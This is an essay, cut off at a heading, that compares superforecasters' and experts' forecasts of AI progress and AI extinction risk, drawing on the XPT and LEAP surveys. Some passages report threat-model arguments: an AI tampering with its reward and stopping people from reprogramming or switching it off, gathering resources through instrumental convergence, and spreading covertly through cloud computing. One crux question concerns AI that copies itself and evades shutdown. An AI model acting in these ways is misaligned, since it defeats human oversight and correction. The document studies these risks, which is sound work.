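Experts on nuclear proliferation kept a forecasting advantage over non-experts for 25 years. On average, they gave a probability of 72% to countries that became nuclear powers in that time, compared with 52% from non-experts, and 9% to countries that did not, compared with 13%. They were also less prone to false alarms. Events that experts gave a probability above 50% failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the reverse, on the theory that specialists have a professional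 interest in making their subject look dangerous.

Expertise made no difference to the accuracy of forecasts about borders at any horizon. At all three horizons, both groups were more accurate than a forecast that simply used the true frequency, though the margin was somewhat smaller at 25 years (an error score of 0.15 against 0.17) than at five (0.06 against 0.09).

This is modest evidence. The expert advantage on proliferation depends on three countries, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each. Tetlock and colleagues call the study exploratory and admit that they chose favourable questions. Still, it is one of very few studies to measure forecasting skill over decades, and it found that skill among specialists. It does not support the idea that good generalists stay more accurate than experts over long horizons.

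The geopolitical track record also can't help choose between 0.38% and 3%. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and the instructions told them to round down to zero if they thought the probability was closer to 0 than to 10%. A forecaster who believed either figure would therefore have answered zero, as forecasters did in 65% of all their answers.

### Where the skill stops

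One view is that forecasting skill declines the further ahead people forecast, because an event in 2100 depends on many more intermediate steps than an event next month, and any of them can go unexpectedly. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, an essay on the early results of one tournament, takes this view and argues that participants' long-range answers read "more like opinion polls" than predictions. On this view, superforecasters should still be good at predicting what AI will do within a year, but their forecasts for the end of the century deserve little extra trust.

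Another view is that superforecasters' skill is limited to certain types of subject. In geopolitics, much of the useful evidence is in the newspapers and history offers plenty of similar cases to count, so a careful newcomer can get close to a specialist within days. Chess is at the other extreme, because a newcomer with good sense about probabilities still won't beat a master after a week's reading. If AI is closer to chess, superforecasters will struggle with AI questions even when the answer is only months away. Arb Research leans this way on machine learning, with about 40% confidence, and suggests recruiting capable machine-learning practitioners who enjoy forecasting. It reasons that predicting how models improve with scale requires understanding how they work.

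The long-range study partly supports both views. Errors grew with time on both topics, as the horizon account implies. But they grew about two and a half times faster on borders than on proliferation, and even at five years expertise helped on one topic and not on the other. The length of the forecast therefore can't be the whole explanation. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb follows well-understood engineering, whereas political science has no comparable principles for predicting when a border will move.

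The evidence on superforecasters themselves is also mixed. Political knowledge was one predictor of accuracy in the tournament, which suggests that some of their skill came from knowing about politics. But they stayed accurate across many topics, and Mellers and Baker's team found that they tied with or beat other groups on laboratory tests of judgment. Those tests need little subject knowledge, however, and the tournament's varied topics all came from the news.

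If superforecasters' skill doesn't extend to AI, that alone doesn't mean AI experts' estimates deserve more weight. Chess masters learn from thousands of lost games, but nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting AI catastrophes. Some parts of the problem, such as how much computing power developers will have in five years, may resemble the proliferation questions, where specialists had an advantage. Whether governments would react in time to a dangerous system seems more like the border questions, where specialists had no advantage.

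Tetlock and colleagues argue that the superforecasters' record deserves some weight on AI, because giving it none implies certainty that a sharp break has made the record completely uninformative. I think they are right, but their argument shows only that the weight is above zero. Extinction from AI by 2100 lies outside the range in which superforecasters' skill has been measured, whether that skill is limited by how far ahead they forecast or by subject.

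### The arithmetic of rare events

One might hope to settle the matter by waiting and keeping score. That works for ordinary questions but hardly at all for rare ones. We have already seen that survival to 2100 would favour the forecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a factor of only about 1.027. To reach odds of 20 to 1, we would need the two groups to give the same pair of figures for N independent dangers, none of which happened, where

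$$N = \frac{\ln 20}{\ln 1.027} \approx 113$$

A single occurrence favours the experts by a factor of 0.03/0.0038, or about 7.9, which cancels about 78 quiet results. One occurrence among 113 dangers would still leave the forecasters ahead by about 2.5 to 1, but two would put the experts ahead by about 3 to 1.

Dividing the century into years doesn't speed this up. Each year without a catastrophe provides little evidence, and the likelihood ratios for all the years from 2022 to 2100 multiply to the same 1.027. Asking many questions about AI doesn't help much either, because their answers aren't independent. If AI systems turn out to be easy to control, most of the feared disasters won't happen, and the whole set of questions will count for little more than one.

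Errors of this size barely change ordinary tournament scores, so a superforecaster could estimate every rare danger eight times too low and still keep that status. If a forecaster says 0.38% for events that happen 3% of the time, her average Brier score will be only 0.0007 worse than that of someone who says 3%. The proliferation experts' lead over the non-experts, averaged over all three horizons, was 0.023, more than thirty times as large.

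Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophic risks. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the danger occurs, someone who said 3% loses 3.5 points, someone who said 0.38% loses 5.6, and someone who said zero loses infinitely many. This method penalizes careless dismissal properly, but only if the event happens.

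In Tetlock and colleagues' data, proliferation experts in 1997 gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and non-experts gave 13%. No one did, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether the true risk was tiny or the world was lucky. Even if the risk had been 5% every year, the chance of getting through 25 years without a nuclear war would have been about 28%.

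Extinction forecasts are even harder to score, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. Any tally will therefore show survival, so the lowest estimate will always score best, even if it was exactly zero. Some philosophers would discount even the factor of 1.027, because any observer will see survival whichever estimate was right. Scores on smaller, more frequent disasters could show whether superforecasters' very low probabilities are generally sound, but not whether AI is one of the cases where those probabilities are too low.

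## How superforecasters have done on AI questions

Some of the XPT's questions resolved within about three years, including several about AI. An outsider who has to choose between superforecasters and experts on AI can use those questions to compare the two groups' accuracy. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for the 38 resolved questions, which also covered weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

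### The first scores from the XPT

The institute found that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile.

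Individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the recent trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which then didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities, and that both suit such rules. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it showed no advantage over extending the trend.

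Combining forecasts helps because people's mistakes partly cancel, but only the mistakes they don't share. Write each forecaster's error as c + e, where c is an error everyone makes and e is her own, independent of the others' and with variance σ². The expected squared error of an average of n forecasters is then

$$c^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If the shared error c is 10 percentage points and the spread of individual errors σ is 20, a single forecaster's typical error is about 22 points and the average of 88 forecasters is off by about 10. Adding a thousand more forecasters would barely reduce that error. Medians behave in much the same way.

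On AI, the forecasters did share an error. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to four results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (school competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
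| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group expected progress this fast, but the experts gave each result between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 on the experts', which would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same improvement in language models lay behind all four, so anyone who underrated it was likely to miss them all. Counted as a single surprise, the results favour the experts by only about 3 to 1. The right figure is somewhere in between, and "Setting the weights and using the result" discusses how much weight to give it. The institute picked out these four results as surprising,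 and the 38 questions included other indicators of AI progress, so the averages may exaggerate how badly both groups did on AI overall.

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

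The superforecasters predicted less technical progress than the experts in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI but more accurate on climate technology, which may be part of the reason the groups tied overall. It also suggests that superforecasters may tend to expect slow change in general, rather than having a blind spot specific to AI. Expecting slow change usually works well over two or three years, but not for a technology that is improving quickly.

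### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The institute had hoped the resolved questions would help it judge whose long-run estimates to trust. If the most accurate near-term forecasters had also given the lowest or highest estimates of extinction, that would have been some evidence for those estimates. The institute sorted participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the various risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

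The two groups forecast about equally well on short-term questions, which undercuts the simplest argument for deferring to either. That argument assumes that one group forecasts better and that skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones, and concludes that the better group's extinction estimate is more likely to be right. Deferring to the most accurate individuals, whichever group they came from, would tell an outsider very little, because the most accurate quarter did not consistently lean towards either high or low estimates.

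The result also weakens the argument for low estimates based on reciprocal scores, because that argument assumes that people who predict others' answers well also predict events well. When the institute measured accuracy against events, it found no link between accuracy and low estimates.

A correlation near zero doesn't prove that skill is irrelevant, though. Scores from 38 questions contain a lot of luck, which hides real relationships. If ρ is the reliability of the accuracy scores (the correlation between scores from two similar sets of questions), then

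$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\rho}$$

The institute's summary gives no reliability figure. If reliability is 0.3 and the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is also 0.3, the expected correlation in the data is only 0.16. With 169 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the study would miss a relationship of this size almost half the time. Data from more resolved questions might still show that skilled forecasters tend to give higher, or lower, risk estimates.

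### The 2021 forecasts and the virology test

Forecasters had also underestimated AI before the XPT. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned predictions from Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting contests with cash prizes. Its forecasters expected the best score on MATH to be about 13% in June 2022, and it was about 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was about 68%. But they slightly overestimated how well image classifiers would resist deliberately altered pictures.

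Steinhardt published this comparison in July 2022, while the XPT was under way, so participants could have known that forecasters had just been badly wrong about MATH. Yet the superforecasters gave only a 9.3% chance to the score that models later reached. Hypermind's forecasters were not superforecasters in the sense used here, so the two cases suggest that skilled generalists commonly make this mistake.

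Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress in a study of biological weapons, a subject closer to the question of catastrophe. For *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* (July 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. Most said 2030 or later. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already reached that level.

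The median expert in the study put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained abilities of this kind. Models already had them when the experts answered, so by the experts' own reasoning the 1.5% figure applied. The real danger may not have increased fivefold, because a written test is much easier than growing a virus. But anyone who adopted the 0.3% because the experts held it would also have adopted their mistaken belief about when AI would gain these abilities.

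### Forecasters who expected fast progress

People who expect AI to transform the world soon might have the opposite bias. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, examined this using a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

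| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
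| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Even this group did not generally overestimate AI. Its forecasts were almost exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low for Cybench and OSWorld, and too high for SWE-bench Verified. It underestimated revenue by nearly half and greatly overestimated public concern. It also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which the company did.

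The AI Digest and XPT forecasts are not directly comparable. The AI Digest forecasters looked one year ahead rather than two or three, and some answered after OpenAI had announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. They also came mainly through the website's newsletter and posts on X, so they already followed AI closely.

Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate in predicting the next year's results on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems for AI systems), and the small advantage of those with later dates was not statistically significant. Accuracy on benchmarks therefore didn't show who was right about the longer run, much as short-run accuracy in the XPT didn't show who was right about extinction.

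### What LEAP's forecasters have predicted

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that often questions the same people again. Its panel of 339 experts includes highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of leading AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the first three waves, the experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress overall. The median expert also expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

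Experts in the fourth wave, in November and December 2025, underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commenting on the results pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that no earlier model had solved. Each additional solution raises the score by almost seven points, so the size of the jump is weak evidence of how much better the model was. But the experts knew the size of the set and still expected this score to take years.

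In the fifth wave, participants predicted when AI would overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI forecasting, which uses superforecasters' accuracy in 2024 as its baseline. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to the description of superforecasters as "bullish" on this point. Many of them had argued that an AI win would mean little, since the baseline is fixed, many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, and developers can enter many systems until one wins by chance. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but these objections come from the forecasters' own written reasons.

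Even the superforecasters' date now looks late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the best AI systems were probably level with the superforecasters, though the results did not show that they were ahead. Other contests are also close. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup and humans took only two of the top five places, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

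The eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about AGI. Its definition was a commercial AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, and the year in which this would happen if it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

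| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panelists agree AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% | – |
| Year of AGI, if that happens | 2047 | 2050 | – |
| Year AI completes 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours |

If AGI arrives this century, superforecasters think it is as likely as not to come by 2047, and experts by 2050. The panel gave AGI only an 80% chance of arriving this century, so the overall chance is about 40% by 2047 for superforecasters and by 2050 for experts. People often quote the two years without mentioning the condition.

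The task lengths in the table come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It measures how long a skilled human takes to complete each software task, then finds the longest tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. At the start of the survey, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel had expected about 3.5 hours at the end of the year, so most of the increase it expected happened in under three weeks.

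Wave nine, in May and June 2026, was about risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. Superforecasters evidently do not dismiss the possibility of AI disasters in general. The median expert gave a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100, as defined in the XPT, if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. "Why the two groups disagree" discusses what faster progress implies for the risk.

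In the same wave, both groups gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, but it was close to the event in the question.

LEAP's tenth wave, in June and July 2026, turned to AI's benefits. Most of the outcomes it covers are decades away. For example, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* puts US life expectancy in 2100 at 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The institute does not appear to have published an accuracy score for LEAP as a whole, so for now the only evidence on its accuracy comes from individual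 questions, and commentators are more likely to notice the ones where AI surprised people.

### Has the old bias gone?

Superforecasters' and experts' forecasts of AI progress have largely converged. In 2022, superforecasters thought fast progress was much less likely than experts did. By 2026, they expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did, and expected AI to complete long software tasks two years sooner.

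In LEAP's first and eighth waves, panelists rated the impact AI would have by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which cut the gap between the groups by about half.

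Raising their estimates after a surprise counts in the superforecasters' favour, since good forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes. But a forecaster can be right about where AI stands today and still be wrong about how fast it is improving. Suppose the length of task an AI can complete doubles every four months, and a forecaster assumes it doubles every seven. She expects it to grow about 3.3-fold (2^(12/7)) in a year, but it actually grows eightfold (2³). If she then corrects her estimate of the current length but keeps her assumed rate, next year's forecast will be too low by the same factor of about 2.4, and the error will recur every year she updates this way.

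The recent forecasts seem to continue this pattern rather than correct the bias. The panel's forecast of growth from 1.5 hours to about 3.5 by the end of 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months, but AI systems achieved most of that growth almost immediately. The LiveCodeBench and ForecastBench predictions also appear to have been too slow, with results arriving within months in both cases. The AI Digest survey did include overestimates, for example on SWE-bench Verified. But no published set of LEAP forecasts has been too fast as often as too slow.

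The experts were wrong on these questions too. Their median for LiveCodeBench was far too low, and their predicted date for ForecastBench was later than the superforecasters'. So a superforecaster can move towards the experts' estimates without becoming more accurate.

There is another reason to doubt that the new AGI dates reflect a settled judgment. The median date in a large survey of AI researchers moved from 2061, in results published in 2018, to 2047 in a 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether this change was a response to real progress or came from an old tendency to place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead. LEAP's medians of 2047 and 2050 also fit that tendency, since they are 21 and 24 years ahead of 2026. LEAP returns to the same people, so later rounds can help show which explanation is right. The forecasters were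 probably responding to evidence if their dates stay near 2047 and 2050 as the years pass, and probably weren't if the dates keep moving so that AGI is always about two decades away.

The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has said so, the superforecasters will have missed another AI development that the experts also thought unlikely, though less so. If he hasn't, the experts' lead on AI questions will shrink only slightly, because both groups thought that outcome very likely.

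## Why the two groups disagree

Superforecasters and experts now give similar dates for AGI. If their disagreement in 2022 was about the pace of AI progress, their estimates of extinction risk should be converging too. The XPT teams' written reasons, the tournament's closing survey and three later studies suggest that the groups disagreed mainly about what powerful AI would do once it existed.

### What the XPT teams argued

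Each team summarised its members' reasons for high and low estimates. Some members doubted that AGI would arrive in time to matter. They thought that it would take at least one scientific breakthrough beyond scaling up existing kinds of model, and that AI enthusiasts had a long record of failed predictions. Others replied that AI had lately progressed faster than most experts predicted. One argued that ten years earlier, most researchers would have thought systems such as PaLM, a large language model from Google, very unlikely by 2022.

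The sceptics also asked how an AGI could leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that about 10,000 belong to tribes that avoid contact with the outside world. Another compared such people to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate because they pose no threat. Teams also expected humans to fight back. An AI trying to kill everyone would first have to take control of chip factories, mines and robots, and the armed forces of several nuclear powers could attack it while it did so.

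Worried members answered that an AI wouldn't have to hunt people down. It might release an engineered pathogen, or start a nuclear war through systems that armies had adopted without understanding them. It might also kill people as a side effect. One team imagined an AI that removed oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, and another imagined an AI that cooled the planet because computers run better in the cold.

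The teams also disagreed about whether an AI would have a motive to harm anyone. Some sceptics thought it would be more likely to control people than destroy them, since people are a useful resource, and that it could find far more materials in space. One team's AI expert took the opposite view, describing a system that learns to maximise a reward and might find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it. People who noticed would want to reprogram it or switch it off, so it would have a reason to stop them.

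Sceptics also expected people to keep AI away from dangerous systems. They saw no reason to put AI in charge of nuclear weapons, because faster decisions would add little and a misread sensor could start a war. Worried members thought that companies and governments would give AI control of important systems anyway because it would run them much more efficiently. They also thought that safety research was falling behind, and one of them cited the Hypermind contest, in which forecasters had underestimated AI progress on most measures but overestimated it on the one most closely related to safety.

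### Testing the strongest arguments

The possible survival of isolated populations is probably not the main reason for the superforecasters' low figures. It matters a great deal to the XPT's definition of extinction, because a few surviving tribes would keep the population above 5,000, but hardly at all to its definition of catastrophe, which up to 90% of humanity could survive. If it were the main reason, the two groups should have been much closer on catastrophe than on extinction. The experts' median was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction, so on a logarithmic scale the catastrophe gap was about five sixths of the extinction gap. Both groups made a large allowance for survivors. The superforecasters' extinction median was 18% of their catastrophe median, and the experts' was 25% of theirs.

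The argument also depends on the assumption that an AI would kill people one settlement at a time. A much colder planet or an atmosphere without enough oxygen would also kill remote tribes, although changes on that scale would need enormous industrial capacity and people would probably see them coming.

Human resistance is a better argument for the sceptics because it lowers the chance of catastrophe as well as extinction. The argument holds if an AI has to build up physical power slowly and in plain view. One team argued that an AI could instead spread through existing cloud computing and improve its own software, so people might notice little until late. Armies may also depend on the same systems by then. Nobody in 2022 had evidence that could settle how visible such a build-up would be.

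The worried members' strongest argument, which specialists call instrumental convergence, was that a capable system will usually achieve its goal better, whatever that goal is, if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. A system that is merely indifferent to people could therefore be dangerous, so saying that an AI is as likely to turn out kind as cruel does little to answer the argument. But in 2022 the argument rested almost entirely on reasoning about systems that did not yet exist, and how much weight to give such reasoning was one of the deepest disagreements between the groups.

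### Timelines and danger

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to estimate the chance of extinction again, this time assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the economy as profoundly. The table compares the answers with the same people's original medians.

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
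|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, caused by AI, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

If the groups had disagreed only about when AGI would arrive, this assumption should have brought their answers together. It narrowed the gap from about ninefold to sixfold. To see how much of the gap was about timing, suppose that AI can cause extinction by 2100 only if AGI arrives by 2070. Write E for extinction by AI and A for AGI by 2070. Then

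$$P(E) = P(A) \times P(E \mid A)$$

Superforecasters put the risk at 0.225% overall and 1% if AGI arrives by 2070, which implies a 22.5% chance that it does. The experts' figures of 2% and 6% imply a 33% chance. The ninefold gap in overall risk is therefore the product of a 1.5-fold difference over whether AGI arrives by 2070 and a sixfold difference over how dangerous it would be. The institute reached a similar view, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, that superforecasters' doubts did not mainly reflect an expectation that technical progress would stall.

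Judging by their figures for 2200, the groups also imagined the danger differently. The experts added only one percentage point for the 22nd century, as if most of the danger came with the arrival of AGI. The superforecasters added two points. If AGI arrives around 2060, their answers amount to a steady risk of about 0.02% a year from then until 2200.

This survey is a weak basis for precise conclusions. Only 23 experts answered, and people who reply in whole percentages can't express small differences. The question also asked for the probability of human extinction without saying that AI had to be the cause. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the medians for extinction from all causes by 2100 were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for all the experts together, the same figures each group gave in this survey assuming AGI. Taken literally, the answers mean that AGI doesn't change the total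 risk. Participants probably didn't mean that, but some may have counted pandemics and nuclear war, in which case the superforecasters' figure for AI alone would be below 1%.

The institute also asked forecasters to assume that world output in some year before 2070 would be more than 15% higher than in any earlier year. Superforecasters again gave 1% and 3%, but the experts' figure for 2100 fell to 3%. One worried participant in a later study explained that such growth would be partly reassuring even if it required very powerful AI, because a world that gets through such a year has probably already built AGI and survived it.

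### A revised figure for superforecasters

LEAP's superforecasters gave AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by 2047 and an 80% chance by 2100, so their figure for 2070 must lie between the two. Multiplying both by the 1% from the closing survey gives a 0.4% to 0.8% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. That is about two to four times the 0.225% those forecasters gave originally, but only one to two times the better-known 0.38%.

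The calculation depends on three assumptions, the most obvious being that medians can be multiplied. The median answers to two questions need not come from the same people, and the LEAP panel is not the XPT group. Good Judgment's superforecasters, who answered a few months after the XPT, already gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070. If the XPT's superforecasters privately agreed, their 1% estimate implied an overall estimate of at least 0.4% in 2022, so part of the apparent rise may come from combining inconsistent answers.

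The two definitions of AGI must also match. LEAP's definition is a system that outperforms top professionals in mainly non-physical jobs, while the closing survey's is one that could replace human labour in general, or an equally profound economic change. AI may meet LEAP's definition years before it can do a plumber's work. If so, AGI by 2070 is less likely under the closing survey's definition than under LEAP's, and the revised figure should be lower too.

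The last assumption is that superforecasters would still give 1% today. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the institute contacted a few of them in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, most had not changed their minds. But if AGI arrives earlier, there are more years before 2100 in which something can go wrong. At the steady yearly risk described above, AGI arriving in 2047 would raise the estimate from 1% to about 1.3%.

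Faster progress might also make AI more dangerous by leaving less time to develop safeguards. LEAP's median expert thought catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress up to 2030 as with slow progress. But multiplying the superforecasters' revised figure by five would be a mistake, because part of the increase comes from AGI being more likely to arrive at all when progress is rapid, and the revised figure already accounts for that.

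The same calculation also raises the experts' estimate. LEAP's experts put the chance of AGI by 2070 in the same range, so the XPT experts' 6% becomes 2.4% to 4.8%. The gap is still sixfold because the newer AGI dates apply to both groups.

### Two months of argument

In its 2023 follow-up project, the institute asked the 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and the 11 concerned participants to work out why they disagreed. It had chosen sceptics whose XPT estimates were below 1% and concerned participants it expected to give estimates above 10%. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's view. The sceptics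 also read recommended essays on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists from organisations such as DeepMind.

The sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to the attention governments and the public were paying to AI after GPT-4. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics, 2%, was still below the lowest in the concerned group, 2.4%.

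The two groups seem to have disagreed despite understanding each other's arguments. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's account of the other side's arguments mostly matched what the other side had written. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 had not.

One of the sceptics' main arguments was that extinction requires many things to go wrong in turn. If there were five steps, a 50% chance at each would give about 3% overall, and a one-in-three chance at each would give 0.4%. Those are almost exactly the XPT's two medians, so moderate differences at every step could produce the eightfold gap.

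A concerned participant replied that survival also requires many things to go right. If developers keep building powerful systems, and each year carries a 0.1% chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of one over 70 years is about 7%. Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about whether a successful safeguard ends the danger for good or only until the next system.

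### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning events, mostly before 2030, whose outcome would change their estimates of the risk. They and the researchers proposed about 250 ideas, and the institute turned the best into forecasting questions. The table shows the median answers to some of the most informative questions.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk if yes / no | Sceptics' risk if yes / no |
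|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |

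The question about the evaluators' finding was one of the best for bringing the groups together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that knowing the answer would close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap on average. The median member of either group would not change their estimate after learning the answers to two popular subjects of debate, whether the US economy would grow by more than 4% a year and whether the government would require tests before AI systems go on sale.

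Arithmetic is part of the reason that nothing moves the sceptics. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Someone at 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of evidence that would raise her to 1%, because a higher chance would put her average above 0.1%. So the sceptics may be willing to change their minds even though they expect not to.

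Of the questions that would be settled before 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics gave no weight to the safety researchers' opinions, while the concerned group gave some to the superforecasters'. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably treated their peers' views as a sign of new evidence, though group loyalty is another possible explanation.

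The groups also wanted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics wanted to see harm, such as an AI interfering in an election, or new technology capable of killing everyone. Concerned participants cared more about whether researchers could control the goals of AI systems. A separate study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), found a similar split. The researchers used interviews with 24 people, mostly AI and existential-risk experts, to write 75 questions about early signs of danger, then had eight superforecasters rate how much the answers would matter. On average, the superforecasters gave their highest rating to the question about an AI that causes large numbers of deaths while the authorities respond badly. But all the experts in that study were worried about AI and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so it can't show whether the superforecasters'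 preference comes from forecasting skill or from doubting the danger.

### The next thousand years

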